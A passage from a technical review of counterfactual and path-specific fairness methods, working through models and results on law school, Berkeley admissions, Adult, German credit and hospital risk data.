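| NEU | 73.2% | 72 | 72.1% | 43 |
| ART | 74.4% | 55 | 69.5% | 12 |
| MET | 69.8% | 48 | 66.1% | 12 |
| MSC | 67.4% | 48 | 63.0% | 12 |

A certificate of 73 points rules out very little. The bounds of 12 points are useful, but accuracy was 4 or 5 points lower than with the looser limit.

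FARE's certificate is consistent with the findings of Lechner and colleagues. It covers only the population that supplied the sample, so a change in who applies can invalidate it. FARE can also bound violations of equalized odds, but only by repeating the calculation among people with the same Y, so that certificate applies to only one task.

A certificate of zero would not establish counterfactual fairness either. In the earlier model X = 2A + U, with U symmetric around 0, an encoder could sort drivers into two cells: an outer cell for those with X more than 3 away from 1, and an inner cell for the rest. Both groups fill the cells in the same proportions, so no predictor that uses only the cells can have a gap between groups, and no adversary can beat chance. But a driver with A = 1 and X = 5 falls in the outer cell, while the same driver's counterfactual record, with A = 0 and X = 3, falls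 in the inner cell. Any predictor that treats the two cells differently therefore treats this driver differently because of A.

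## Predicting law school grades from an inferred latent variable

Kusner and colleagues began with a causal model instead of a comparison between groups. They wrote equations for how race, sex and a latent variable produce a student's scores, inferred the latent variable for each student, and used it to predict first-year grades. Their data came from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, and included each student's race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The outcome Y is FYA, which a school would like to predict when someone applies. Race and sex are the protected attributes, and the authors believed that both bias all three scores, including the outcome.

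### The three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues number their three options from the weakest assumptions to the strongest. Level 1 uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of race or sex. It needs no equations, but it has no inputs here because GPA and LSAT are descendants of race and sex. A Level 1 predictor would therefore have to predict the same grade for every applicant.

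Level 2 postulates a latent cause of the scores. The paper calls it knowledge, written U here. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
U &\sim N(0,\,1)\\
\text{GPA} &\sim N(b_G + w_G U + r_G R + s_G S,\ \sigma_G)\\
\text{LSAT} &\sim \text{Poisson}\big(\exp(b_L + w_L U + r_L R + s_L S)\big)\\
\text{FYA} &\sim N(w_F U + r_F R + s_F S,\ 1)
\end{aligned}
$$

N is the normal distribution, and the Poisson is a distribution for counts whose variance equals its mean. The parameters b, w, r and s are estimated from the data. Race and sex add a fixed amount to the expected GPA, but they multiply the expected LSAT score because they appear inside an exponential. Nothing in the model influences U, so U is not a descendant of A.

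The authors inferred U with Stan, a program that draws samples from a posterior distribution, rather than with a VAE. An applicant has no first-year grade yet, so inference at admission can use only GPA, LSAT, race and sex.

Level 3 treats each score as a part explained by race and sex plus an error term:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{GPA} &= b_G + r_G R + s_G S + \varepsilon_G\\
\text{LSAT} &= b_L + r_L R + s_L S + \varepsilon_L\\
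\text{FYA} &= b_F + r_F R + s_F S + \varepsilon_F
\end{aligned}
$$

The errors must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with each other. The method regresses GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex, then predicts FYA from the two residuals. Suppose the regression gives an average GPA of 3.0 for one group and 3.3 for another. A student in the first group with a GPA of 3.2 has a residual of 0.2. Her counterfactual GPA in the second group is 3.5, which also leaves a residual of 0.2.

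The two models give different accounts of the LSAT unless race and sex have no effect on it. Suppose a change of race would multiply everyone's expected score by 1.2, as Level 2 allows. A student with an expected score of 30 would gain 6 points, and one with an expected score of 40 would gain 8. The Level 3 regression subtracts the same number of points from both, so if Level 2 is the true model, the residual predictor is not exactly fair.

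### What the prediction errors show

Kusner and colleagues trained on 80% of the students, tested on the rest, and measured error as root mean squared error (RMSE). They describe the predictors as logistic regressions, which is odd because the grade is continuous.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
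| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Dropping race and sex raises the error by 0.021, so they carry some information about grades that GPA and LSAT do not. Replacing the two scores with their residuals adds another 0.024. Part of the unaware predictor's accuracy therefore came from information about race and sex in the GPA and LSAT scores.

The Level 3 predictor uses only the residuals, which are uncorrelated with race and sex. Together with race and sex, they contain the same information as the full predictor's four inputs. If both predictors are linear, the difference in their squared error, about 0.08, is therefore roughly the variance in grades that race and sex explain by themselves. Since the authors consider FYA biased, some of the lost accuracy is accuracy at reproducing that bias.

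Level 2 does slightly worse than Level 3, by 0.011, because it compresses two scores into one uncertain quantity. The paper presents this as a tradeoff for making a weaker assumption. I wouldn't rely much on the size of the difference, since the table has one number per predictor and no margin of error.

The table also lacks a predictor that gives everyone the average grade, which would be perfectly fair. The paper's plots label FYA as a z-score, and if its standard deviation is 1, that constant predictor would have an RMSE of 1. None of the four predictors has an RMSE far below that. Silva, a co-author of the original study, describes the data as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva ranked samples of 40 students by a linear regression and found that the rankings agreed poorly with those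 based on actual grades.

### A fairness check that assumes the model

Nobody can observe the grades a student would have had with a different race. To test the full and unaware predictors for counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues therefore assumed that the Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data and generated scores for students with their actual race and sex, then again with race or sex switched. They then fitted the predictors to both sets of scores and plotted the two distributions of predicted grades, which should coincide if a predictor is fair.

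The full predictor's grade predictions changed when race was switched between white students and Black, Asian or Mexican students. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern but was closer to fair. Switching sex made little difference to either predictor.

The authors attribute the result for sex to the fitted weights, which were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women for GPA, and 1.1 for both for LSAT. Sex therefore had almost no effect in the model that a predictor could pass on. The full predictor also takes sex as a direct input, so its weight on sex must also have been small, or have cancelled the effect of sex through the scores. Nothing in the design of these predictors prevents unfairness by sex, so the same methods could be unfair in a population where sex affected the scores more.

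Comparing whole distributions can also hide individual changes. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, U has the same distribution in both, and switching sex raises every woman's predicted grade by 0.1 and lowers every man's by 0.1. If the plot pools everyone, the original and counterfactual curves coincide even though every prediction has changed.

The check did not include the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors, whose fairness rests on the non-descendant lemma and the assumed equations. Its stated goal was to see how the algorithm behaves with finite samples when the truth is compatible with the model. The check can therefore show that a predictor is unfair under the model, but not that the model is wrong.

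### An estimate of U can depend on A

The lemma covers any function of U, but even with a correct model, a school has only an estimate of U computed from X and A. A change in A can change that estimate.

Take the model X = (1 + A)U + e, where U and the noise e are independent standard normals. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior for U with

$$
\text{mean} = \frac{(1+a)\,x}{(1+a)^2+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{(1+a)^2+1}.
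$$

Now take a person with U = 1 and e = 0:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded X | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior mean of U | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posterior variance of U | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The estimate of U changes from 0.5 when A = 0 to 0.8 when A = 1, even though the person has the same U in both worlds, the model is correct and the inference is exact. When A = 1, U has twice the effect on X while the noise stays the same size, so X is more informative about U. When A = 0, the posterior mean stays closer to the prior mean of 0. For a person with U = −1 and no noise, the estimate is −0.5 when A = 0 and −0.8 when A = 1. Being in group 0 therefore lowers the estimate for people with high U and raises it for people with low U.

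If a school admits everyone whose posterior mean exceeds 1, it admits 7.9% of group 0 and 13.2% of group 1, although U has the same distribution in both. An independence penalty on random draws from the posterior would not correct this gap, because the draws, pooled within each group, are exactly standard normal in both. Their variance is the variance of the posterior means plus the posterior variance, which is 0.5 + 0.5 in group 0 and 0.8 + 0.2 in group 1.

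The LSAT equation in the law school model has the same feature. Race multiplies the expected score, and a Poisson count with a higher mean gives more information about U. In an invented example, the weight on U is 0.2 and the typical score is 25 in one group and 36 in the other. From the LSAT alone, a student with U = 1 who scores exactly as expected gets a posterior mean for U of roughly 0.5 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The paper does not report the race weights, so the size of the effect in the real data is unknown. The LSAT weights are equal for both sexes, which implies no such effect for sex.

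### Two ways to run the counterfactual

The example does not contradict the lemma, whose proof infers U from the person's actual record in both worlds.

The alternative is to compute the counterfactual record and run the whole system on it, including the inference of U. This matches the criterion more closely, since a school in the counterfactual world would have only the counterfactual record. It is also a more demanding test, because if an auditor instead holds the encoder's output fixed while switching A, every encoder passes, even one that copies X.

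In the example, a predictor that uses only X and A passes the demanding test only if it gives everyone the same output. For any two numbers s and t, a person with U = t − s and e = 2s − t has X = s when A = 0 and X = t when A = 1. The predictor must therefore give the same output for s in group 0 as for t in group 1, whatever s and t are.

In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) build a representation that combines U with the average of a person's real and counterfactual features. They prove that any predictor using it is perfectly counterfactually fair for the first kind of counterfactual, where the distribution of U given the actual record stays fixed while A changes. For the second kind, they measure the average absolute difference between predictions for real and counterfactual records. In the law school tests, A was sex, and a VAE supplied both U and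 the counterfactuals.

| Test | Ordinary predictor | Predictor with the fair representation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with known equations | 1.250 | 0.000 |
| Law school, VAE with one latent block | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| Law school, VAE with two latent blocks | 0.134 | 0.108 |

The theorem predicts zero in every row. The results probably differ from zero because the encoder infers a different U from the counterfactual record, and because decoding back to the original A does not exactly restore the original features. The simulation avoided both problems by using the known equations and the known U. An encoder could not have recovered U there, because the simulation had two latent factors and only one feature.

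Zuo and colleagues also compared their method with a predictor that used only U and the non-descendants of A. They reported its effect as zero because it used no descendants, and put a dash in the tables. But the encoder that produced U for this comparison had A among its inputs, so they should have measured this predictor's effect too.

The ordinary predictor's effect of 0.135 seems to conflict with the earlier finding that sex hardly mattered. This may be partly because the effect is measured with absolute differences, which cannot cancel across people as shifts in a pooled distribution can. The decoder's reconstruction errors would also count as effects of sex, so part of the 0.135 may have nothing to do with sex.

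### When the gap disappears

The gap disappears if A only shifts X by a constant. If X = cA + U + e, the posterior mean is (x − ca)/2. With c = 2, the person with U = 1 and e = 0 has X = 1 when A = 0 and X = 3 when A = 1, and the estimate is 0.5 in both cases. More generally, if X = f(A) + h(U, e), the posterior depends on the record only through x − f(a), which equals h(U, e), and A does not affect h(U, e). The GPA equation in the Level 2 model has this form, but the LSAT equation does not.

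Level 3 residuals rely on the same property. If X = (1 + A)U with no noise, the average of X is 0 in both groups, so regressing X on A gives a coefficient of 0 and the residual is X itself. A person's residual then doubles when A changes from 0 to 1. A school can check for this by comparing the spread of the residuals across groups.

The gap also disappears if X and A determine U exactly. Without noise, anyone who knows the equation X = (1 + A)U can recover U by dividing X by 1 + A. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) gives a general condition for a single variable, which is that the posterior for U is a single point if the variable's equation is strictly monotone in U. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that U can be recovered this way. They prove that, under this assumption,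 a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it gives the same output for a record and its counterfactual, so the two ways of running the test agree.

Generali Lince and colleagues call exact recovery a common assumption in this field and describe their setting as Level 2. The law school model does not satisfy that assumption, because two noisy scores cannot determine U exactly.

Zhou and colleagues expect that exact recovery is unnecessary in practice if X carries enough information about U. More features help. Suppose each of n features equals (1 + A)U plus its own independent noise. For a person with U = 1 whose noise terms are all zero, the estimates are as follows.

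| Features | Estimate if A = 0 | Estimate if A = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.007 |

The law school study had two features.

When there are few features, a designer who accepts fresh noise in the counterfactual world can close the gap by discarding information. In the one-feature example, dividing X by 2 in group 1 gives U plus noise of variance 0.25. Adding independent noise of variance 0.75 makes the result as noisy as X is in group 0. The predictor's input then has the same distribution in both groups for any given U, but predictions for group 1 become less accurate.

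### Published objections and replies

*The Causal Round Trip* comes close to stating the problem.

*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) divides the error in an estimate of U into three parts: one from an imperfect inversion algorithm, one from imperfect learning, and one that remains even for the best possible estimate when the causal model is not invertible. The one-feature example has only the third part, which matters for fairness because its size depends on A. For the person with U = 1 and no noise, the estimate is off by 0.5 when A = 0 and by 0.2 when A = 1.

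Papers on fairness usually attribute such failures to defects in the model or its training. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (2020) reports that some information from A leaks into the inferred U under the ordinary ELBO, and *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) adds latent variables to handle a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that generated the data. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) object that the data do not identify the latents, and that inferred latents may be correlated with A and bias the predictions. These problems are real, but fixing them would not remove the gap in the example, where the model is correct and the inference is exact.

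Ma and colleagues avoid inferring U. They train a network to generate counterfactual values of the features that A influences, and penalise the predictor when its outputs for the real and generated features differ. This tests the predictor a school would use. But their identification result assumes that the affected feature is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of its noise, so it again relies on exact recovery.

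Silva warns against confusing a mathematical construct with a latent variable that has a causal meaning. Silva directly criticizes *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), whose proof uses a predictor's own output as the estimate of U, but adds that many researchers have made this mistake, "present company included". Silva also defends using A to infer U, since the definition of counterfactual fairness requires the actual X and A to establish whose counterfactual is in question. That justifies conditioning on A, but the resulting estimate of U may still differ between the actual and counterfactual worlds.

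Silva also suggests building the predictor from a person's features under each value of A, for example as a weighted sum, which avoids having to interpret U. The true sum is the same in both worlds because it always contains the same two values, but a school sees only one of them and must estimate the other. In the one-feature example, the person with U = 1 and no noise has X = 1 under A = 0 and X = 2 under A = 1, for a true sum of 3. The best estimate of that sum is 2.5 from the record with A = 0 and 3.2 from the record with A = 1.

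## Berkeley admissions and the dispute over forcing independence

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of A on a prediction, which is sometimes too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants to graduate study. The usual explanation is that women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. If a university treats men and women alike within each department, it has arguably done nothing unfair, but a prediction based on department would still change with sex.

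*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (preprint by Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam, 2018; revised version published by Chiappa alone, 2019) proposes a weaker criterion for such cases. The modeller sorts the causal paths from A to Y into fair and unfair ones. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had A been different along the unfair paths only. At Berkeley, the path from sex through department to admission counts as fair, and the direct path from sex to admission as unfair. If the modeller calls every path unfair, the criterion becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out.

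### Correcting only the unfair routes

Chiappa and Gillam introduce the method with a linear model. The version here has invented coefficients and leaves out C, the recorded features that A does not influence, such as age:

$$M = 2A + e_M, \qquad L = A + M + e_L, \qquad Y = A + M + L + e_Y.$$

M and L are features, and each e is independent noise. The modeller decides that A should not affect Y directly or through M, but accepts the effect that starts with A → L. Suppose a person has A = 1, M = 3 and L = 5, and the baseline is A = 0.

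1. Infer the noise terms from the record: e_M = 3 − 2 = 1 and e_L = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.
2. Set A to 0 in the equations for M and Y, but leave it at 1 in the equation for L.
3. Recompute the features with the same noise: M = 0 + 1 = 1 and L = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
4. Predict Y from the corrected values: 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

The uncorrected prediction is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The correction removes 5 points: one from the direct arrow, two that reach Y directly from M, and two that pass from M through L. The path-specific prediction is therefore 4. Setting A to 0 in all three equations would give 3, because that would also remove the one point from the fair route. L has to change even though A → L is fair, because L also depends on M.

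Two earlier methods discard more information about the person. Nabi and Shpitser's method limits the size of the unfair effect during training and then averages over M and L instead of using the person's own values. If the unfair coefficients were set to zero, everyone with A = 1 in the example would get a prediction of 1. Kilbertus and colleagues choose coefficients that make the unfair terms cancel. In the example, this gives a predictor such as L − M, which does not depend on e_M.

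### The variational version

Subtraction cannot recover the noise if a feature is a category or its equation is an unknown curve. The general method therefore gives each feature that needs correcting its own latent, U_M for M and U_L for L, and trains a VAE to infer them. The encoder sees A, C, M and L but not Y. To make a prediction, the system

1. draws U_M and U_L from the encoder,
2. decodes a corrected M from U_M with A at the baseline,
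3. decodes a corrected L from U_L, the corrected M and the person's actual A, and
4. predicts Y from the corrected features with A at the baseline, averaging over several hundred draws.

The method learns the latents and the predictor together, whereas Kusner and colleagues infer the latents first and then fit the predictor. The training objective also includes the MMD penalty from the variational fair autoencoder, applied to each latent separately.

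### The Berkeley test

Berkeley admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women among 4,526 applicants, by Chiappa and Gillam's count. In these data, sex makes no difference to admission once department is fixed, so there was no direct discrimination for the method to remove. Chiappa and Gillam therefore altered the admission decisions to favour men and disadvantage women. In the altered data, department alone predicted admission with 67.9% accuracy, and adding sex raised this to 71.6%. A method that removed the direct effect of sex and kept everything else should be about 67.9% accurate.

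Since the alteration affected both sexes, neither could serve as the baseline, so the system averaged its predictions over both values of A. If a department admits 80% of men and 40% of women, and the sexes are equally common, everyone who applies there gets a 60% predicted chance of admission. Department needed no correction, but Chiappa and Gillam passed it through a latent variable to see how much information that would lose. After training on 3,500 applicants, the system scored 67.1% on the other 1,026.

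The shortfall of 0.8 points is about eight applicants, so encoding and decoding the department reduced accuracy very little. The published results include accuracy but no comparison of predictions for the two sexes, so fairness is harder to judge. The test was also easy, with one feature and a target accuracy that could be reached by predicting from department alone. The 2019 version omits the experiment.

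### Results on Adult and German

For the Adult income data, A was sex, and the unfair paths were the direct path from sex to income and every path through marital status. Effects of sex through education, occupation and working hours were allowed unless they passed through marital status first. In the preprint, the independence penalty was added after 5,000 training steps.

| Training steps | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | MMD for the marital-status latent |
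|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 0.0611 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 0.0007 |
| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 0.0003 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 0.0003 |

Without the penalty, the marital-status latent differed clearly between men and women. The penalty removed nearly all of the measured difference within 3,000 steps and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. By 20,000 steps, corrected accuracy had fallen to what Chiappa and Gillam call the level of a dummy classifier, although the MMD was no lower than at 15,000 steps.

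The 2019 version varied the weight of the penalty instead. Accuracy fell from 81.2% with no penalty to 73.4% with the heaviest. Chiappa takes about 78% as the fair figure because, at the weight that produced it, the histograms of the latents looked similar for men and women. This comparison between groups was made by eye, one latent dimension at a time. Chiappa did not measure how much sex still affected the predictions along the unfair routes.

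These results are a good argument against averaging over features. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.4% accurate with the unfair effect limited to almost nothing, and 73.8% accurate with a limit too loose to constrain the model. Nearly all of its lost accuracy therefore came from ignoring people's own features, and very little from the fairness constraint.

On the German credit data, the unfair paths were the direct arrow from sex and those through savings, housing and checking account status. Accuracy was 76.0% at every penalty weight, the same as without correction. The preprint had found similar latents for men and women in this data and concluded that the model fitted well. But the test set had only 300 people, and the same result would appear if sex had little influence on the predictions to begin with.

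### Does a good model need an independence penalty?

Kusner and colleagues had already objected to this kind of penalty, calling the one in the variational fair autoencoder "neither necessary nor sufficient" for counterfactual fairness. They argue that the equation by which A and U produce X needs a causal justification, and that once it has one, the inferred distribution of U needs no correction. They do accept penalties on dependence for learning the causal model itself.

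Chiappa and Gillam reply that the assumed model may not match the process that produced the data. They simulated data in which the true equation for M had an extra non-linear term in A and C, then fitted the linear model to it. The inferred noise absorbed the extra term and so depended on A. A separate latent variable trained without a penalty did the same. They say Kusner and colleagues left out this safeguard. Chiappa's 2019 version no longer names them but still calls the safeguard necessary.

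A short derivation shows when each side is right. Write q(u | a) for the group-averaged latent of group a. Suppose that inference is exact, so the encoder gives the model's own posterior p(u | x, a), and that the model fits each group, so the real records follow the model's p(x | a). Then

$$q(u \mid a) = \int q(u \mid x, a)\, p_{\text{data}}(x \mid a)\, dx = \int p(u \mid x, a)\, p(x \mid a)\, dx = p(u \mid a) = p(u).$$

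The second equality uses both conditions, and the last holds because the model makes U independent of A. Each group's average therefore equals the prior, so the groups match and there is nothing for the penalty to correct except sampling noise. Kusner and colleagues are right in this case.

Ordinary training already pushes in this direction. Averaged over a group, the KL penalty in the ELBO splits into two parts:

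$$E_{x \mid a}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid x, a)\,\|\,p(u))\big] = I_a(X; U) + \mathrm{KL}(q(u \mid a)\,\|\,p(u)).$$

The first part measures how much the latent reveals about individual records within the group, and the second measures how far the group's average lies from the prior. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses the ungrouped version of this identity to show that training pulls the average towards the prior. It also describes "holes", regions that are likely under the prior but where encoders place almost no records. Approximate inference can be the cause even when the decoder is held fixed. According to *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018), a flexible encoder may reduce its approximation error while introducing extra correlation among the averaged latents.

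To see the effect of a misspecified model, suppose that M = 2AC + V, where V is the real background factor and is symmetric around 0. The groups are equal in size, and in each group C is 2 for a third of people and −1 for the rest. A modeller fits M = αA + γC + U, which has no product term. The best fit is α = 0 and γ = 1, so the inferred U is V − C in group 0 and V + C in group 1. U averages 0 in both groups, but its distributions are skewed in opposite directions, which an MMD penalty would detect. A person with A = 1, C = 2 and V = 0 has M = 4. The fitted model infers U = 2 for this person and still gives M = 4 when A is changed to 0, although the true counterfactual value is 0. All of A's influence has passed into the latent variable, as Chiappa and Gillam warned.

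Now let C be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best fit has the same coefficients, but V − C and V + C now have the same distribution, so the penalty is zero even though the model is just as wrong. A person with A = 1, C = 1 and V = 0 has M = 2, and the model still returns 2 after the switch when the right answer is 0. Comparing the groups among people with the same C would have exposed the problem. In *SPARC*, Tian, He and colleagues (2024) build on a similar conditional requirement. They reduce path-specific fairness to a conditional independence constraint, and prove that satisfying it is enough to eliminate the unfair effect. They want to avoid estimating counterfactual probabilities, which is infeasible for data such as medical images.

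So a clear difference between the group-averaged latents means that the model fits poorly or that inference is inexact, but a match doesn't establish a good fit or counterfactual fairness. On Adult, the difference of 0.0611 was a reason to distrust the model for marital status. The modeller could respond by improving the decoder, which is consistent with Kusner and colleagues' position, or by forcing the latents to match across groups. Chiappa forces a match by splitting the noise into a part that is encouraged to be independent of A and a remainder that is withheld from the predictor.

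Forcing the latents to be independent of A can remove the influence of A that they have absorbed, but it can also remove V. Chiappa found that heavier penalties merged the separate peaks in the latents' histograms, which she reads as a loss of information. If the groups differ in U for reasons other than A, the penalty removes that difference too.

### What the 2015 penalty compares

Kusner and colleagues' criticism rests partly on a misdescription of the penalty used by Louizos and colleagues. The penalty compares only the group-averaged latents, without fixing X. Kusner and colleagues describe it as requiring the distribution of U given X and A = a to be close to its distribution given the same X and A = a′, which would give similar latents to two people from different groups with identical features.

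The requirement that Kusner and colleagues describe and the actual penalty give different results in the red-car model X = 2A + U. Drivers from different groups with the same X have different values of U, so the correct latent violates the described requirement. A latent that satisfied it would depend on X alone, just as the insurer looks only at colour. The correct latent passes the actual penalty because U has the same distribution in both groups.

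Their conclusion still holds after the correction. The penalty is not sufficient, because shuffling latents within a group doesn't change its value, and it is not necessary when the model fits the data and inference is exact. However, the labelled version of the 2015 model cannot fit its fairness datasets, because it wrongly assumes that Y and A are independent in them.

### Who decides which routes are fair

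The method takes the list of unfair paths as an input. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* calls the usual reading of the Berkeley case "a judgement call". Applicants have some say in which department they choose, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of role models in some professions. Chiappa (2019) makes the narrower claim that the effect through department is not unfair "as far as the college is concerned". Using the same graph and data, a college reviewing its own admissions committees could accept that path, while a government asking why few women enter a field could reject it.

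Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, define unfairness in a dataset as the presence of an unfair causal path. They apply this definition to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants' risk before trial, and argue that anyone evaluating a model has to consider the unfairness behind its training data. Their definition makes the disagreement explicit, but people still have to decide which paths are unfair.

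Even after people agree on the labels, the data may not be able to separate the effects along different paths. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as preparation in mathematics, affects both an applicant's choice of department and chance of admission there. The preprint's appendix shows that the direct effect of sex is then not identifiable from the recorded variables. The preprint suggests that a latent-variable model could learn the missing distributions by maximising the likelihood. That would produce an estimate, but models with different direct effects could have the same likelihood.

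The graph can also be in doubt. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares an expert-drawn graph with those that several algorithms infer from heart failure data, and analyses fairness along the separate paths in each graph.

### A pipeline for health records

In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) sort all variables into four groups so that they don't have to draw a detailed graph: the protected attribute A, the outcome, the patient's clinical record, and a set of confounders. This gives three effects to estimate. The direct effect is the change in the probability of a positive label when A changes and the record stays as it was. The indirect effect passes through the record, and the spurious effect comes from the confounders.

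Sorting the variables also requires judgement. Kashyap and colleagues treat the frequency of medical visits as a confounder, using it as a proxy for factors such as access to care and trust in the health system. But if race or gender affects how often people see a doctor, visit frequency is a descendant of A, and its influence is part of an indirect path.

They predicted four conditions among patients already at risk, using hospital records for three and Medicaid claims for the fourth, schizophrenia. The table gives the estimated direct effect in the data, in a baseline model trained without fairness constraints, and in a model that received neither race nor gender.

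| Condition | Attribute | Data | Baseline model | Model without race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Gender | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
| Lupus | Gender | −0.002 | −0.038 | −0.089 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Race | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Schizophrenia | Race | 0.018 | 0.120 | 0.014 |

The baseline models' direct effects were between 2.4 and 24 times those in the data. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without attention to fairness add unfairness unpredictably. The factor of 24, for heart attacks, is unreliable because the effect in the data was indistinguishable from zero. The models' effects also depend on the cut-off that turns risk scores into yes-or-no labels, which was chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity. For a rare disease, such a cut-off usually flags many more people than will fall ill, which can enlarge the differences between groups.

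The last column raises a more serious doubt, because its estimates of the direct effect for heart attack, lupus and diabetes are far from zero. A model that receives neither race nor gender cannot have a direct effect of either, since its output stays the same whenever the record and the confounders do. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the estimation step kept only the parts of the record most useful for predicting the outcome, so influence through the discarded parts would count as direct. In simulations with 750 record features and 100,000 patients, selecting features this way reduced the average error in the direct effect from 32% to 11%, but with 10,000 patients the error was still 46%. The schizophrenia result is the most convincing of the four, because the estimated direct effect fell almost to zero when the model no longer received race.

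The direction of the indirect effects is also unclear, because the paper treats a positive value as favouring the group coded 1 for heart attacks but the group coded 0 for diabetes.

Kashyap and colleagues chose which effects to reduce in each case by comparing the estimates with known disparities, such as the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black patients. They then tried a range of remedies. Accuracy here is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is chance. These were among the better results:

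| Condition | Remedy | AUROC, before and after | Direct effect, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Remove the features that differ most by gender | 0.812, 0.695 | 0.073, −0.006 |
| Lupus | Remove the features that differ most by gender | 0.625, 0.680 | −0.038, −0.009 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Penalise all three effects in training | 0.723, 0.689 | 0.033, −0.011 |
| Schizophrenia | Choose features that predict well and differ little by race | 0.759, 0.758 | 0.120, −0.004 |

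No remedy was best in every case, and simple feature selection often did as well as methods designed for causal fairness. For heart attack prediction, resampling the data to block the unfair paths also removed the direct effect and kept AUROC at 0.808, but it left most of the indirect effect. Suppressing one effect could increase another. In the schizophrenia model, penalising only the indirect effect raised the direct effect from 0.120 to 0.177.

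Learning Fair Representations, the 2013 clustering method that Louizos and colleagues used as a comparison, reduced AUROC to 0.50–0.52 in all four conditions. Its path-specific effects were close to zero on the three hospital tasks, as they would be for any model that predicts almost nothing. The pipeline did not include a VAE. Kashyap and colleagues say choosing the best model for a given task would require further discussion with clinical experts.

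## Hospital risk prediction with generated counterfactual patients

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) relaxes counterfactual fairness by comparing a patient's real and counterfactual predictions only if the patient's outcome is the same in both worlds. This approach doesn't require sorting causal paths into fair and unfair ones.

The data came from Stanford's hospitals and covered 129,633 adults, with one admission each. At 11:59 pm on the day of admission, a model predicted whether the patient would stay at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3% did). It used 368,117 yes-or-no features, nearly all of which recorded whether a particular diagnosis, procedure, prescription, test order or type of visit appeared in the patient's history. Race or ethnicity, gender and age each served as A in separate experiments. The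 results below are for race or ethnicity unless stated otherwise.

### Why they reject demographic parity

In this population, 23.9% of Black patients and 18.7% of Asian patients had long stays. Demographic parity would therefore rule out even a perfect predictor, which was Hardt and colleagues' objection to it. Pfohl and colleagues think this matters in medicine because underestimating a patient's risk may leave a disease untreated, while overestimating it exposes the patient to the costs and side effects of unnecessary treatment. They accept that parity would be appropriate if every patient preferred a positive prediction regardless of the outcome.

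They favour equalized odds instead. If each type of error does a fixed amount of harm, equalized odds gives every group the same average benefit among patients with the same outcome. They add that the optimal predictor satisfies it, but this is true only of a perfect predictor, not of the best one the data allow. Suppose a test identifies patients with a 60% risk of a long stay, everyone else has a 20% risk, and these risks are the same in both groups. Half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are high-risk. A hospital that flags the high-risk patients catches 75% of the long stays in group 1 but only 50% of those in group 0. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) later showed that even a predictor that is the best possible for every group generally has error rates that differ between groups.

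The 2019 paper concedes that recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, as in the policing example, and that predicting them accurately could therefore do further harm.

### Individual equalized counterfactual odds

Equalized odds is a group average, so it permits arbitrary treatment of individuals. Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose *individual equalized counterfactual odds*, which requires, for every record (x, a), every other group a′ and both outcomes y,

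$$p(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) \mid x, a, Y_{a} = y) = p(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) \mid x, a, Y_{a'} = y).$$

They explain the equation as counterfactual fairness restricted to cases where the real and counterfactual outcomes match. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) repeats the equation and the explanation.

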